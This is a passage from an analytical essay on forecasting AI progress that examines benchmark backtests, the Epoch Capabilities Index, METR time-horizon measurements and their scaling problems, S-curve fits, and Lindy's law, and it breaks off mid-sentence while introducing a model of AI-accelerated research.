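The forecast used the route from date through Elo because nearly every frontier model had a public Elo rating, even though PC-1 had done better in the backtest. Computation wasn't an option for most of these models because their developers no longer published it.

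An agent's score also depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting good performance from a model through prompts, tools and extra attempts. With the simple setup that Pimpale and colleagues built, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public setup using the same model reached 62.2%. They therefore made a low forecast from results with their own setup and a high one that also used the best results on public leaderboards. They made only one forecast for RE-Bench because it had no public results from strong elicitation.

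*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists the best results known around the end of 2024. These starting scores serve as no-change forecasts. The results a year later come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | No-change forecast | Low forecast | High forecast | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
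| Cybench | 45% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The high forecasts are the ones to judge against these results, because the results are the best that anyone reported. The SWE-bench forecast was 6 points too high and the Cybench forecast 16 points too low. The no-change forecasts missed by 19 and 37 points, so extrapolation helped a great deal on both. (The 45% on Cybench comes from a US government test that many people overlooked at the time. Starting from the better-known 35% makes no-change look even worse.)

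The RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was also closer than the no-change forecast, but still far too low. The comparison is a little unfair to Pimpale and colleagues, because the scores they used, the best of which was 0.51, came from METR runs with little effort at elicitation. The 1.13 also covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues' central forecast was that scores would reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level about a year before the central date but within the interval, which was wide enough to be hard to miss.

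The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they were fitted mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length. The results on Cybench and RE-Bench are consistent with that warning.

The SWE-bench forecast, by contrast, was too high. It predicted 87%, but scores were near 80%, perhaps partly because of flaws in the benchmark. In its review, Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, since earlier analyses had found that only 5% to 10% of problems were faulty, and various models had together solved 87% of them all. But in February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so an agent whose code was always right could have scored as low as 84%. The audit also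 found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which may explain how models together solved more than 84%. The forecast may therefore have been more accurate about the models' ability than about their scores.

### A test by hand on Epoch AI's index

Anyone can run a cruder test with Epoch AI's records by drawing a straight line through the best ECI score on each of two dates and extending it to a third date. All the scores below except the last come from Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026.

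GPT-4 scored 126.2 when it came out on 14 March 2023. By 9 April 2024, the best score was GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6, a rise of 1.4 points in 392 days, or 1.3 points a year. Extending that trend another 485 days, to GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, gives 129.4, but GPT-5 scored 150.0.

If the same exercise starts from April 2024, the best score rose by 22.4 points between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5, or 16.9 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September 2026, 392 days after GPT-5. Continuing at that rate gives 168.1 for that date, and Epoch AI scored the model at 167.

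| Forecast for | Trend forecast | No-change forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 129.4 | 127.6 | 150.0 |
| 3 September 2026 | 168.1 | 150.0 | 167 |

The trend forecast beat the no-change forecast both times. In the first case it missed by 21 points, only 2 fewer than no-change. In the second it missed by 1 point, while no-change missed by 17. The second success doesn't depend entirely on GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, and the same trend line predicted 164.1.

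The first forecast was too low partly because it started from GPT-4, which The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls an outlier at launch. A line that starts from an unusually good model will be too flat, because other developers spend the next year catching up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses records from December 2021 onwards and estimates a rise of 8.3 points a year before April 2024. Using that slope raises the forecast for August 2025 to about 139, which halves the error but leaves 11 points unexplained.

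Measurement error doesn't explain the rest. The 90% intervals run from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 123.0 to 128.8 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the 1.4-point rise between them is small relative to the uncertainty in either score. But even if we take the bottom of GPT-4's interval and the top of GPT-4 Turbo's, the forecast again comes to about 139.

A forecaster who kept updating could have noticed the faster pace well before GPT-5. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, 15 points above GPT-4 Turbo's score eight months earlier. Extending the line through those two scores to August 2025 gives 156.6, almost 7 points too high, while assuming no change from o1 gives a forecast about 7 points too low. The trend forecast would therefore have been barely more accurate than the no-change forecast, because eight months was too short a period to measure the new rate.

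### What hindsight adds to the test

Nobody could have made the first forecast in April 2024, because Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and neither model had come out by then. Epoch AI also estimates all the scores together, so results on new models and benchmarks can change the scores of old ones. GPT-5.5 Pro's score, for example, rose from 159.35 in May 2026 to 161.71 in September. A change that size hardly affects a miss of 21 points, but it could easily turn a miss of 1 point into a miss of 3 in the next edition.

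The test also uses dates and a method chosen after the results were known. A better check is the trend line that Epoch AI fitted to data as of 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra's release. The last record in that data was Claude Fable 5 from June, so the forecast extends almost three months past it. The forecast for 3 September was 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. The actual score of 167 was inside the interval. It was 1.7 points above the trend line and 4.5 points above the no-change forecast. This is one success over a short period, but it relies far less on hindsight than the calculation by hand.

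### A state-based forecast on the same index

The ECI comparisons so far have compared trend forecasts only with a no-change forecast. Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by six months lets us add a state-based forecast. At the end of May 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.0 in the September edition. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the table shows what each method would have predicted for the best open model on that day and the day before.

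| Method | Forecast | Miss on 15 July (GLM-5.2, 152.0) | Miss on 16 July (Kimi K3, 157.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month lag: the best closed score in mid-January | 155.1 | 3.1 too high | 2.3 too low |
| Trend: 14 points a year from Kimi K2.6 | 154.3 | 2.3 too high | 3.0 too low |
| No change from Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 1.0 too low | 6.3 too low |

On 16 July, the lag rule was the most accurate method and the no-change forecast was the least accurate. A day earlier, the order was reversed. Records stay level for weeks and then jump, so a smooth forecast will usually be too high just before a release and too low just after one. Testing only on days when record-breaking models are released, as the test by hand did, favours whichever method predicts the most growth.

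A fairer test would average the misses over every day of a long period. On these two days, the average miss was about 2.7 points for both the lag rule and the trend, and 3.7 for no-change. The lag rule and the trend again scored about the same because the closed frontier had been rising steadily.

### Newer test questions for the same models

In the most recent large backtest, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) removed the effect of progress between models by testing each of 19 open models on questions from different years. Their 12 datasets of dated questions cover subjects such as patents, court cases and medical research. Sorting the questions by date gives a series of scores for each model, which can rise or fall even though the model stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which they tested separately, did better on newer news questions but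 worse on newer questions about scientific citations.

Thomas and colleagues then predicted each model's score in the next period from its earlier scores. Compared with the usual practice of averaging all past results, predicting no change from the latest period cut the average error by about a third on yearly data and about a fifth on monthly data.

On the monthly data, all five methods that also used earlier scores beat no-change. They included a straight-line extrapolation and simple exponential smoothing, which averages past scores with more weight on recent ones. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, no-change narrowly won, with an average miss of 0.0851 compared with 0.0854 for the straight line.

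These results are relevant to whether a forecaster should look beyond the latest measurement, but they don't show how fast AI is improving. A month's score comes from a limited number of questions, so it is partly due to luck. Smoothing can beat no-change without extending any trend, because several recent months together give a better estimate of how well the model performs now. Past data is therefore useful partly because it helps measure the present more accurately.

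## Whether the present is measured well enough to forecast from

State-based forecasts of AI need an accurate measurement of today's systems. Trend forecasts need measurements from different years on the same scale, and they also need an accurate measurement of the present if they are to predict when AI will be able to do some real job. Similarly, a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high still shows how fast a pot of water is heating, but it makes the water seem closer to boiling than it is. If its degrees are also unevenly spaced, its readings also give the wrong rate of heating.

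### Few systems have both measurements

Forecasting time horizons from training computation requires models for which both numbers are public. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) describes trying to build such a forecast and finding that the public data couldn't support it. The result was an audit of 62 AI systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026.

| | 27 closed systems | 35 open-weight systems |
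|---|---|---|
| Estimate of training computation | 8 | 35 |
| METR 50% time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

Seven systems are very few for fitting a rule, and none of them is recent, because every closed system from 2026 in the sample lacks an estimate of its computation. The gaps aren't random, because developers of closed models tend to keep their computation secret. Anyone who fills them with data from open models therefore has to assume that both kinds of developer turn computation into capability equally well.

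Costa also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. The squares of the sources' shares add up to 0.542. The inverse of that is 1.85, so the evidence is about as varied as if it came from 1.85 sources of equal size.

That probably overstates the dependence on METR. The audit includes METR's 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems, which makes 52 results, but the two horizons for each system are fitted to the same test runs and are hardly separate evidence. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 out of 45, or 58%. Costa also chose systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's horizons. Still, a flaw in METR's tasks would affect the results for all 26 systems, so the smooth line through them doesn't show that the tasks are sound.

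The audit is a preprint by a single author, who calls the sample curated and lists four systems it leaves out. Its percentages therefore describe that sample and not the whole field. Its finding that computation data are missing is easier to believe, because Pimpale and colleagues had already found the same gap when making their forecasts for January 2026.

### Joining METR's two task suites

METR has published time horizons on two task suites. According to METR, the original suite covers models from 2019 to November 2025, and the current one, Time Horizon 1.1, uses the same method with more tasks. When it switched suites, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out several, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because they would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. A single trend line from GPT-2 to the newest models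 therefore has to combine estimates from both suites.

To see whether the two suites are on the same scale, Costa took seven systems with readings on both and fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor. Costa found a β of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise (2^1.206) on the new one.

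Suppose the two suites agree at a horizon of one hour, and a model with a 15-minute horizon on the old suite is followed 800 days later by one with a four-hour horizon. The doubling time depends on which readings you use.

| Readings | First model | Second model | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite for both | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 4.0 | 200 days |
| New suite for both | 11 minutes | 5.3 hours | 4.8 | 166 days |
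| Old suite, then new | 15 minutes | 5.3 hours | 4.4 | 181 days |

A joined series with many models would also change slope at the switch. Horizons would double every 200 days before it and every 166 days after, which would look like a structural break even though the models kept improving as before. If β were 1, the line could jump at the switch but its slope would not change, and measuring a single model on both suites would be enough to remove the jump.

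A stretch of this size would roughly explain METR's own revision. The new suite cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, and 109 divided by 1.206 is 90. This suggests that the speed-up from the revision came mostly from the change of scale, though it isn't independent confirmation, because both calculations use METR's horizons.

Seven systems are too few to measure the stretch very precisely. Costa calculates that with seven, a fit would reliably detect a departure of β from 1 only if it were about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems. METR reports that the new horizons generally lie within the old confidence intervals. But β stays between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one of the seven systems is left out, so no single system produces the result. Costa's fit also treats the old horizons as exact, and random errors in them would usually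 make β look smaller than it is.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the data. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, each additional point on MMLU corresponded to about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the slope was 0.976, so gains on the two tests were nearly equal. Log-odds give more weight to gains near 100%, so a rise from 80% to 90% counts as much as one from 50% to 69%. A forecaster who combines results from the two tests must first choose a scale, and six systems are too few to show which is right.

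### Hours and difficulty

Even a single suite can have unevenly spaced units. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks for 26 AIs. The simplest version of METR's method assumes that

log-odds of success = a − b log₂(t)

where a is the AI's ability, t is the time a person takes, and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a curve that could bend wherever the data required, and found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

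Where difficulty rises slowly with human time, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. Suppose that each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where each doubling adds only a quarter of a unit. The four doublings from 2 to 32 minutes then add one unit in total, so gaining one unit of ability moves an AI from a 2-minute horizon to a 32-minute one. The same gain moves an AI that starts at 32 minutes only to 64.

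The curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, by all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their corrected horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

This matters less for trend forecasts than for individual horizons. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the AIs' abilities on a suitably rescaled axis, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons, and matched them more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's method estimates an AI's ability from its results on every task, so one flat stretch has little effect on the estimate. The published chart may therefore track growth in ability on these tasks well but give the wrong number of minutes for some points.

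The reanalysis also shows that METR's test runs provide less evidence than their number suggests. When an AI repeats a task, it passes every run or fails every run 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent, so repeating a task adds little information. The human times are also uncertain. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.

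Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the workers METR timed were a small and biased sample drawn from its peers. If they were slow on every task by the same factor, the measured growth rate of the horizon would not change, but a bias that varied with task length would distort it. For example, METR's times come from successful attempts, and the people who succeed on long tasks may be unusually fast. A typical person would then need longer than the recorded time, and METR would understate the growth of the horizon as AIs moved on to longer tasks.

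### Running out of hard tasks

METR can measure an AI's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, only if the AI fails some tasks. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, and a suite's five longest tasks take 16 hours each. An AI that solves three of the five has odds of 3 to 2 at that length, so its horizon is 1.5 times 16, or 24 hours. If it solves four, its odds are 4 to 1 and its horizon is 64 hours. If it solves all five, the tasks set no upper limit on its horizon.

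METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that its original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. By April, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is 11 months of progress at 89 days per doubling and more than two years at 207 days. GPT-5.2 had scored about half as much two months earlier, and Lee concludes that this apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

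Having too few tasks can also distort results well below the ceiling. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, found only six tasks of two to four hours in METR's original data, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed them all. Those failures pulled the fitted curve below the model's actual success rate on shorter tasks. A developer could probably lengthen its model's measured horizon by training it on such contests, whether or not the model got better at other work.

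A 50% success rate is also a low bar, as Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and nobody has data at 95% or 99%. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, a 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to 3 hours at 80%, 38 minutes at 95% and 7 minutes at 99%. Checking the 95% and 99% figures would require well over a hundred tasks of similar length, but METR's 228 tasks are spread over lengths from seconds to about 30 hours.

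In November 2026, METR published a new set of evaluations in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The set includes more open-ended and much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for the added long tasks are estimates, so the top of the new scale depends on judgement about how long the work would take. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line on longer tasks.

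One of the open-ended tasks asked AIs to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. That is evidence of what AIs can do now, but if every model scores zero, the task can't yet show how fast they are improving.

### From index points to hours

Because METR can't measure the best models precisely, some forecasters infer their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes the usual rule of thumb: among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. As a formula,

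new horizon = old horizon × 2^(gain in ECI / 5)

Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. The conversion Ho and colleagues published for their original scale gives almost the same figure, 2.9 a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen faster, at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That would be a doubling every 111 days.

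Small errors in the index produce large errors in the time horizon inferred from it. Epoch AI revised GPT-5.5 Pro's score by 2.4 points between May and September 2026, which under the rule of thumb makes the model's inferred horizon 39% longer.

The rule also can't correct any weakness in METR's tasks, since forecasters estimated it from those tasks. At best it predicts what METR would have measured with a long enough suite. We need results from ordinary work to find out whether such horizons apply there.

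### Results from OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish results on tasks that their staff gave to the companies' own AI agents. Naam compares such results from OpenAI and Google with the horizons inferred from the ECI. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The inferred horizons were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. Both inferred horizons are extrapolations, because the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours.

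OpenAI's figures make the 16 minutes plausible. It published the first set in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a longer series in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The first two rows below are from the November report. The other two come from drawing a straight line through each month's pair of results, with success in log-odds and task length on a logarithmic scale, and using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

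| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. He adjusted OpenAI's results upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, while the line through two points uses the unadjusted results. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because it is far shorter than the tasks in the table. If the success rate on the longer tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have risen only from 133 minutes to 141.

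OpenAI's September report estimated such rates by having an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded. It used the time a human would have taken as a proxy for difficulty. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate a lot. If 30 tasks in every 100 are uncertain and 46% of the rest succeed, the true success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

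The September report also counted tasks in which a person stepped in. This happened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November report's headline figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and Naam notes that OpenAI updated its methodology between the two reports. Joining them into one series would therefore cause the same kind of problem as joining METR's two suites.

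Naam's figure for Google comes from a chart released with the company's Gemini Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it gives a level but no rate of progress.

### Explanations for the gap

Some of the gap may come from comparing different people. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam grants that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33 times to 3.3. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained METR's code, which would reduce the gap to between 1.8 and 6.6 times.

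This reply is strong if OpenAI's time estimates are for its own researchers, who know their code well. But the September report describes the estimates only as the time "a human would take". If the classifier estimated the time for an outside programmer, METR's hours and OpenAI's would already be comparable, and differences in expertise would explain little of the gap.

The success rate also depends on the kind of work. In the November report, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the rate between August and October was 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. A company that delegated monitoring and serving code equally often would record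 a success rate of 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of the tasks, the rate would be 63% with the same agents. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, so part of the rise since March could come from a change in the mix of tasks.

Impossible requests lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of requests have no solution, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. Busy researchers may give agents impossible tasks without noticing, whereas benchmark designers remove them. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for such requests, but its size is a judgement.

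Some of the gap probably reflects a real weakness in judgement that METR's software tasks don't test. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data, and they finished with more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, their complaints were about judgement, which was also the problem when AIs failed to design useful evaluations for METR.

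### What each error does to a forecast

If every measured horizon is off by the same factor, the level is wrong but the growth rate is unaffected. If that factor changes between two dates, the estimated growth rate, in doublings per year, is off by the change in doublings divided by the number of years between the dates.

If the delay between building models and releasing them is constant, say four months, the public record is four months out of date but shows the right rate of progress. If the delay is growing, the record also understates that rate.

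Measurement errors that grow with the horizon or with time distort the slope of the trend. The stretch between METR's suites is one example, and a steady shift towards delegating harder tasks would be another. The ceiling also adds large random errors to the newest models' measured horizons, and these distort the slope most when the record is short. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours instead of 12, the measurement was 2.5 doublings too low. A line drawn to it from a model one year older would then understate progress by 2.5 doublings a year, while a line from a model six years older would understate it by only 0.4 doublings a year.

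For a dated forecast about real work, an error in the level can easily matter more than an error in the rate. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, starting from a level that is 33 times too high makes every date 1.8 years too early. A 20.6% error in the rate, the size of Costa's stretch, shifts dates by only 27 days per doubling, so it would take about 24 doublings to produce as large an error. Forecasts that stay within one measure avoid most of this problem. For example, the lag between open and closed models on the ECI stays the same if the index overstates both kinds equally, but not if open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests.

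Naam believes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, in which case the benchmark slope is wrong for real work too. In OpenAI's figures, the growth rate depends on the success rate chosen. Between March and October, the implied 50% horizon grew at a pace that would double it in about five months, close to METR's pace, while the implied 80% horizon would have taken about 19 months to double. METR's trend carries over to OpenAI's research with a delay of a year or more if the 50% figures are the better guide, but it doesn't carry over to work that has to be reliable if the 80% figures are. The 80% figures depend much more on extrapolation, but an 80% success rate is closer to what an employer would want before leaving an agent unsupervised.

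## Whether the rate of progress stays constant

Extrapolating from a well-measured trend works only while the trend continues. AI progress could slow as it nears some limit, or speed up as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Forecasters have found signs of both in the same few years of data.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see coming

The number of people who have caught a new disease grows exponentially at first, then levels off as the disease runs out of people to infect. Many growing quantities follow an S-curve like this. The simplest version is

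h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h could be a time horizon, K is its ceiling and r is its early growth rate. At the inflection point, t₀, the curve is halfway to the ceiling and stops getting steeper.

Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential E(t) = K e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

h / E = 1 − h/K

At 1% of its ceiling, the S-curve is therefore 1% below the exponential, and at 10% of its ceiling it is 10% below.

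Suppose an exponential trend has brought the time horizon to 11.1 hours. An S-curve with the same start would be at 10 hours if its ceiling were 100 hours, or 11 hours if its ceiling were 1,000 hours. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to tell the three curves apart. After the exponential doubles five more times, it would be at 356 hours, while the S-curves would be at 78 and 262 hours.

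At the inflection point, the S-curve is at half the value of the exponential, and its percentage growth rate has fallen to half the early rate. If measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, forecasters can't expect a clear sign of a ceiling much before then.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the ceiling might already be close. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, whereas METR's own S-curve had put it far in the future.

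The main reason to doubt this date is how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimized the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so that a 20% miss counts the same for every model. Without the logarithm, a 20% miss is 0.4 seconds for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, and 22 minutes for o3, whose horizon was 110 minutes. After squaring, the miss on o3 counts about 11 million times as much. The newest models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and the first five years of data hardly affect it.

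Ge and colleagues don't give the curve's ceiling, but we can estimate it because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. OpenAI released o3 seven weeks before that date. If the curve was near o3's 110 minutes at the inflection point, its ceiling was about 220 minutes.

The curve in the same estimate fits older models badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released 102 days before the inflection point, with a horizon of about an hour. An S-curve that passes through that point and has a ceiling of 220 minutes gives GPT-4 a horizon of about five seconds instead of several minutes. It gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second, though both errors are small when measured in minutes.

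Later models soon passed the ceiling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 four days before the date on the preprint, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Part of the gap between these horizons and the ceiling comes from METR's newer task suite, which gives higher estimates for long horizons. By Costa's estimate of this effect, a ceiling of 220 minutes on the old suite becomes just under five hours on the new one. That is about the bottom of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so that model alone barely rules the ceiling out, but the result for Claude Mythos Preview makes the ceiling very hard to defend.

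### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which a system's horizon depends on two technologies that each follow an S-curve:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from training on more data with larger networks. Reasoning ability is zero for models that developers haven't trained to reason at length. The two multiply because reasoning is of little use to a weak base model.

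One theorem covers a simplified model in which several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. If base ability and reasoning ability each double every 14 months at first, their product doubles every seven months. When base ability levels off, the product doubles only every 14 months, and when reasoning ability levels off too, growth stops. Someone watching only the product could see years of roughly exponential growth even though each component was leveling off.

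In the simplified version, percentage growth can only slow down, which doesn't fit the speed-up of 2024. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's horizons accelerated by 40% around October 2024, a smaller acceleration than it found in its own index. The version Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can accelerate, because reasoning starts at zero and adds a new source of growth when it arrives.

In the two-part version, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues fitted this model to results on individual tasks, so the problem with counting errors in minutes affects their comparison of models but not the fit. In that comparison, the two-part model typically missed by 14 minutes and METR's exponential by 18. Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, since the models were fitted differently and theirs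 has more parameters. With only 15 data points, extra parameters can make a curve fit well even if it predicts poorly.

This two-part model and METR's line give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so the high readings of early 2026, which exceeded both forecasts, don't help to choose between them. After July the two-part model levels off, and the evidence since then is against it. For instance, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly above Epoch AI's trend line for the ECI in September. The ECI doesn't measure time horizons, but a plateau in ability should show up in both measures.

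Ge and colleagues presented their curves as an alternative worth considering and called continued exponential growth plausible. Their more lasting point is that if each technology levels off, extrapolating a steady trend assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. Trend forecasters accept this and say that a long record of breakthroughs is a reason to expect more. But the record doesn't guarantee that the next breakthrough will add as much as reasoning did, or that it will arrive before the gains from reasoning level off.

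### How long an unexplained trend lasts

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that every exponential ends eventually. The airspeed record, for example, rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when nobody had a good enough reason to pay for the next generation. But he argues that people keep predicting the end too soon. Solar forecasters kept expecting annual installations to level off, and the United Nations kept expecting falling birth rates to stabilize.

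Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. Farmer and Lafond's backtests are a fairer sample. The trends they tested usually persisted, though beyond 11 years progress tended to fall short of the trend.

For a trend whose causes we don't understand, Alexander proposes a default known as Lindy's law, which is that the trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. The rule follows from a single assumption. Suppose a trend has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total, and that we are looking at it at a random moment in its life. Then T/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which is the same as T/L being at most T/(T + t). The probability of that is

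P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half. Alexander illustrates the rule with a geyser. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption in the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

He dates the present era of AI from 2019, so T is seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%. He also says the trend will last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The average is infinite because the formula gives too much probability to very long durations for it to be finite.

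The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024. Counting from that date, the trend's age, T, is about 2.6 years by November 2026.

| Further years | Chance that the trend lasts, counted from 2019 | Chance that it lasts, counted from April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 72% |
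| 2 | 78% | 57% |
| 5 | 58% | 34% |
| 10 | 41% | 21% |

Either column is defensible. "AI keeps improving quickly" has been true since at least 2019, while "the index rises by 14 points a year" has been true only since 2024. A forecaster who needs a specific rate should use the second column, which gives a 43% chance that the rate changes within two years.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People start to argue about a trend when it becomes striking, which may be late in its life. The formula belongs to a family called Pareto distributions, in which a trend that has lasted T years has probability (T/(T + t))^a of lasting t more. Assuming a random moment gives a = 1, but if a were 2, the median for a seven-year trend would be 2.9 more years, and if a were one half, it would be 21. Alexander himself asks what a Pareto distribution would even mean for AI.

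In all these cases, a trend becomes less likely to end in any given year as it gets older. Many other things become more likely to end as they age. An 80-year-old, for example, doesn't have an even chance of living another 80 years. A trend that needs ever more money and electricity could be like that too, because each year of growth uses up some of what is left. Alexander agrees that knowledge of the causes should override the rule, so the rule works best as a check on people who claim to know that the end is near but can't say why.

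The rule also gives no direction. A trend can end by speeding up.

### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems help to build better AI systems, the rate of progress depends on how capable they are now. Such a process can still be Markov, since the past matters only through today's capability. But its drift rises with capability, so a rate fitted to past data is too low for forecasting future progress.

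A small model shows the size of the error. Suppose an AI index stands at 100, and researchers working without AI would add 10 points a year. Each 10 points above 100 lets AI raise the speed of research by 20% of its original level. Research may also get harder as the easy ideas run out, so let d be the rise in difficulty for each 10 points. Writing n for the number of tens above 100, the model is

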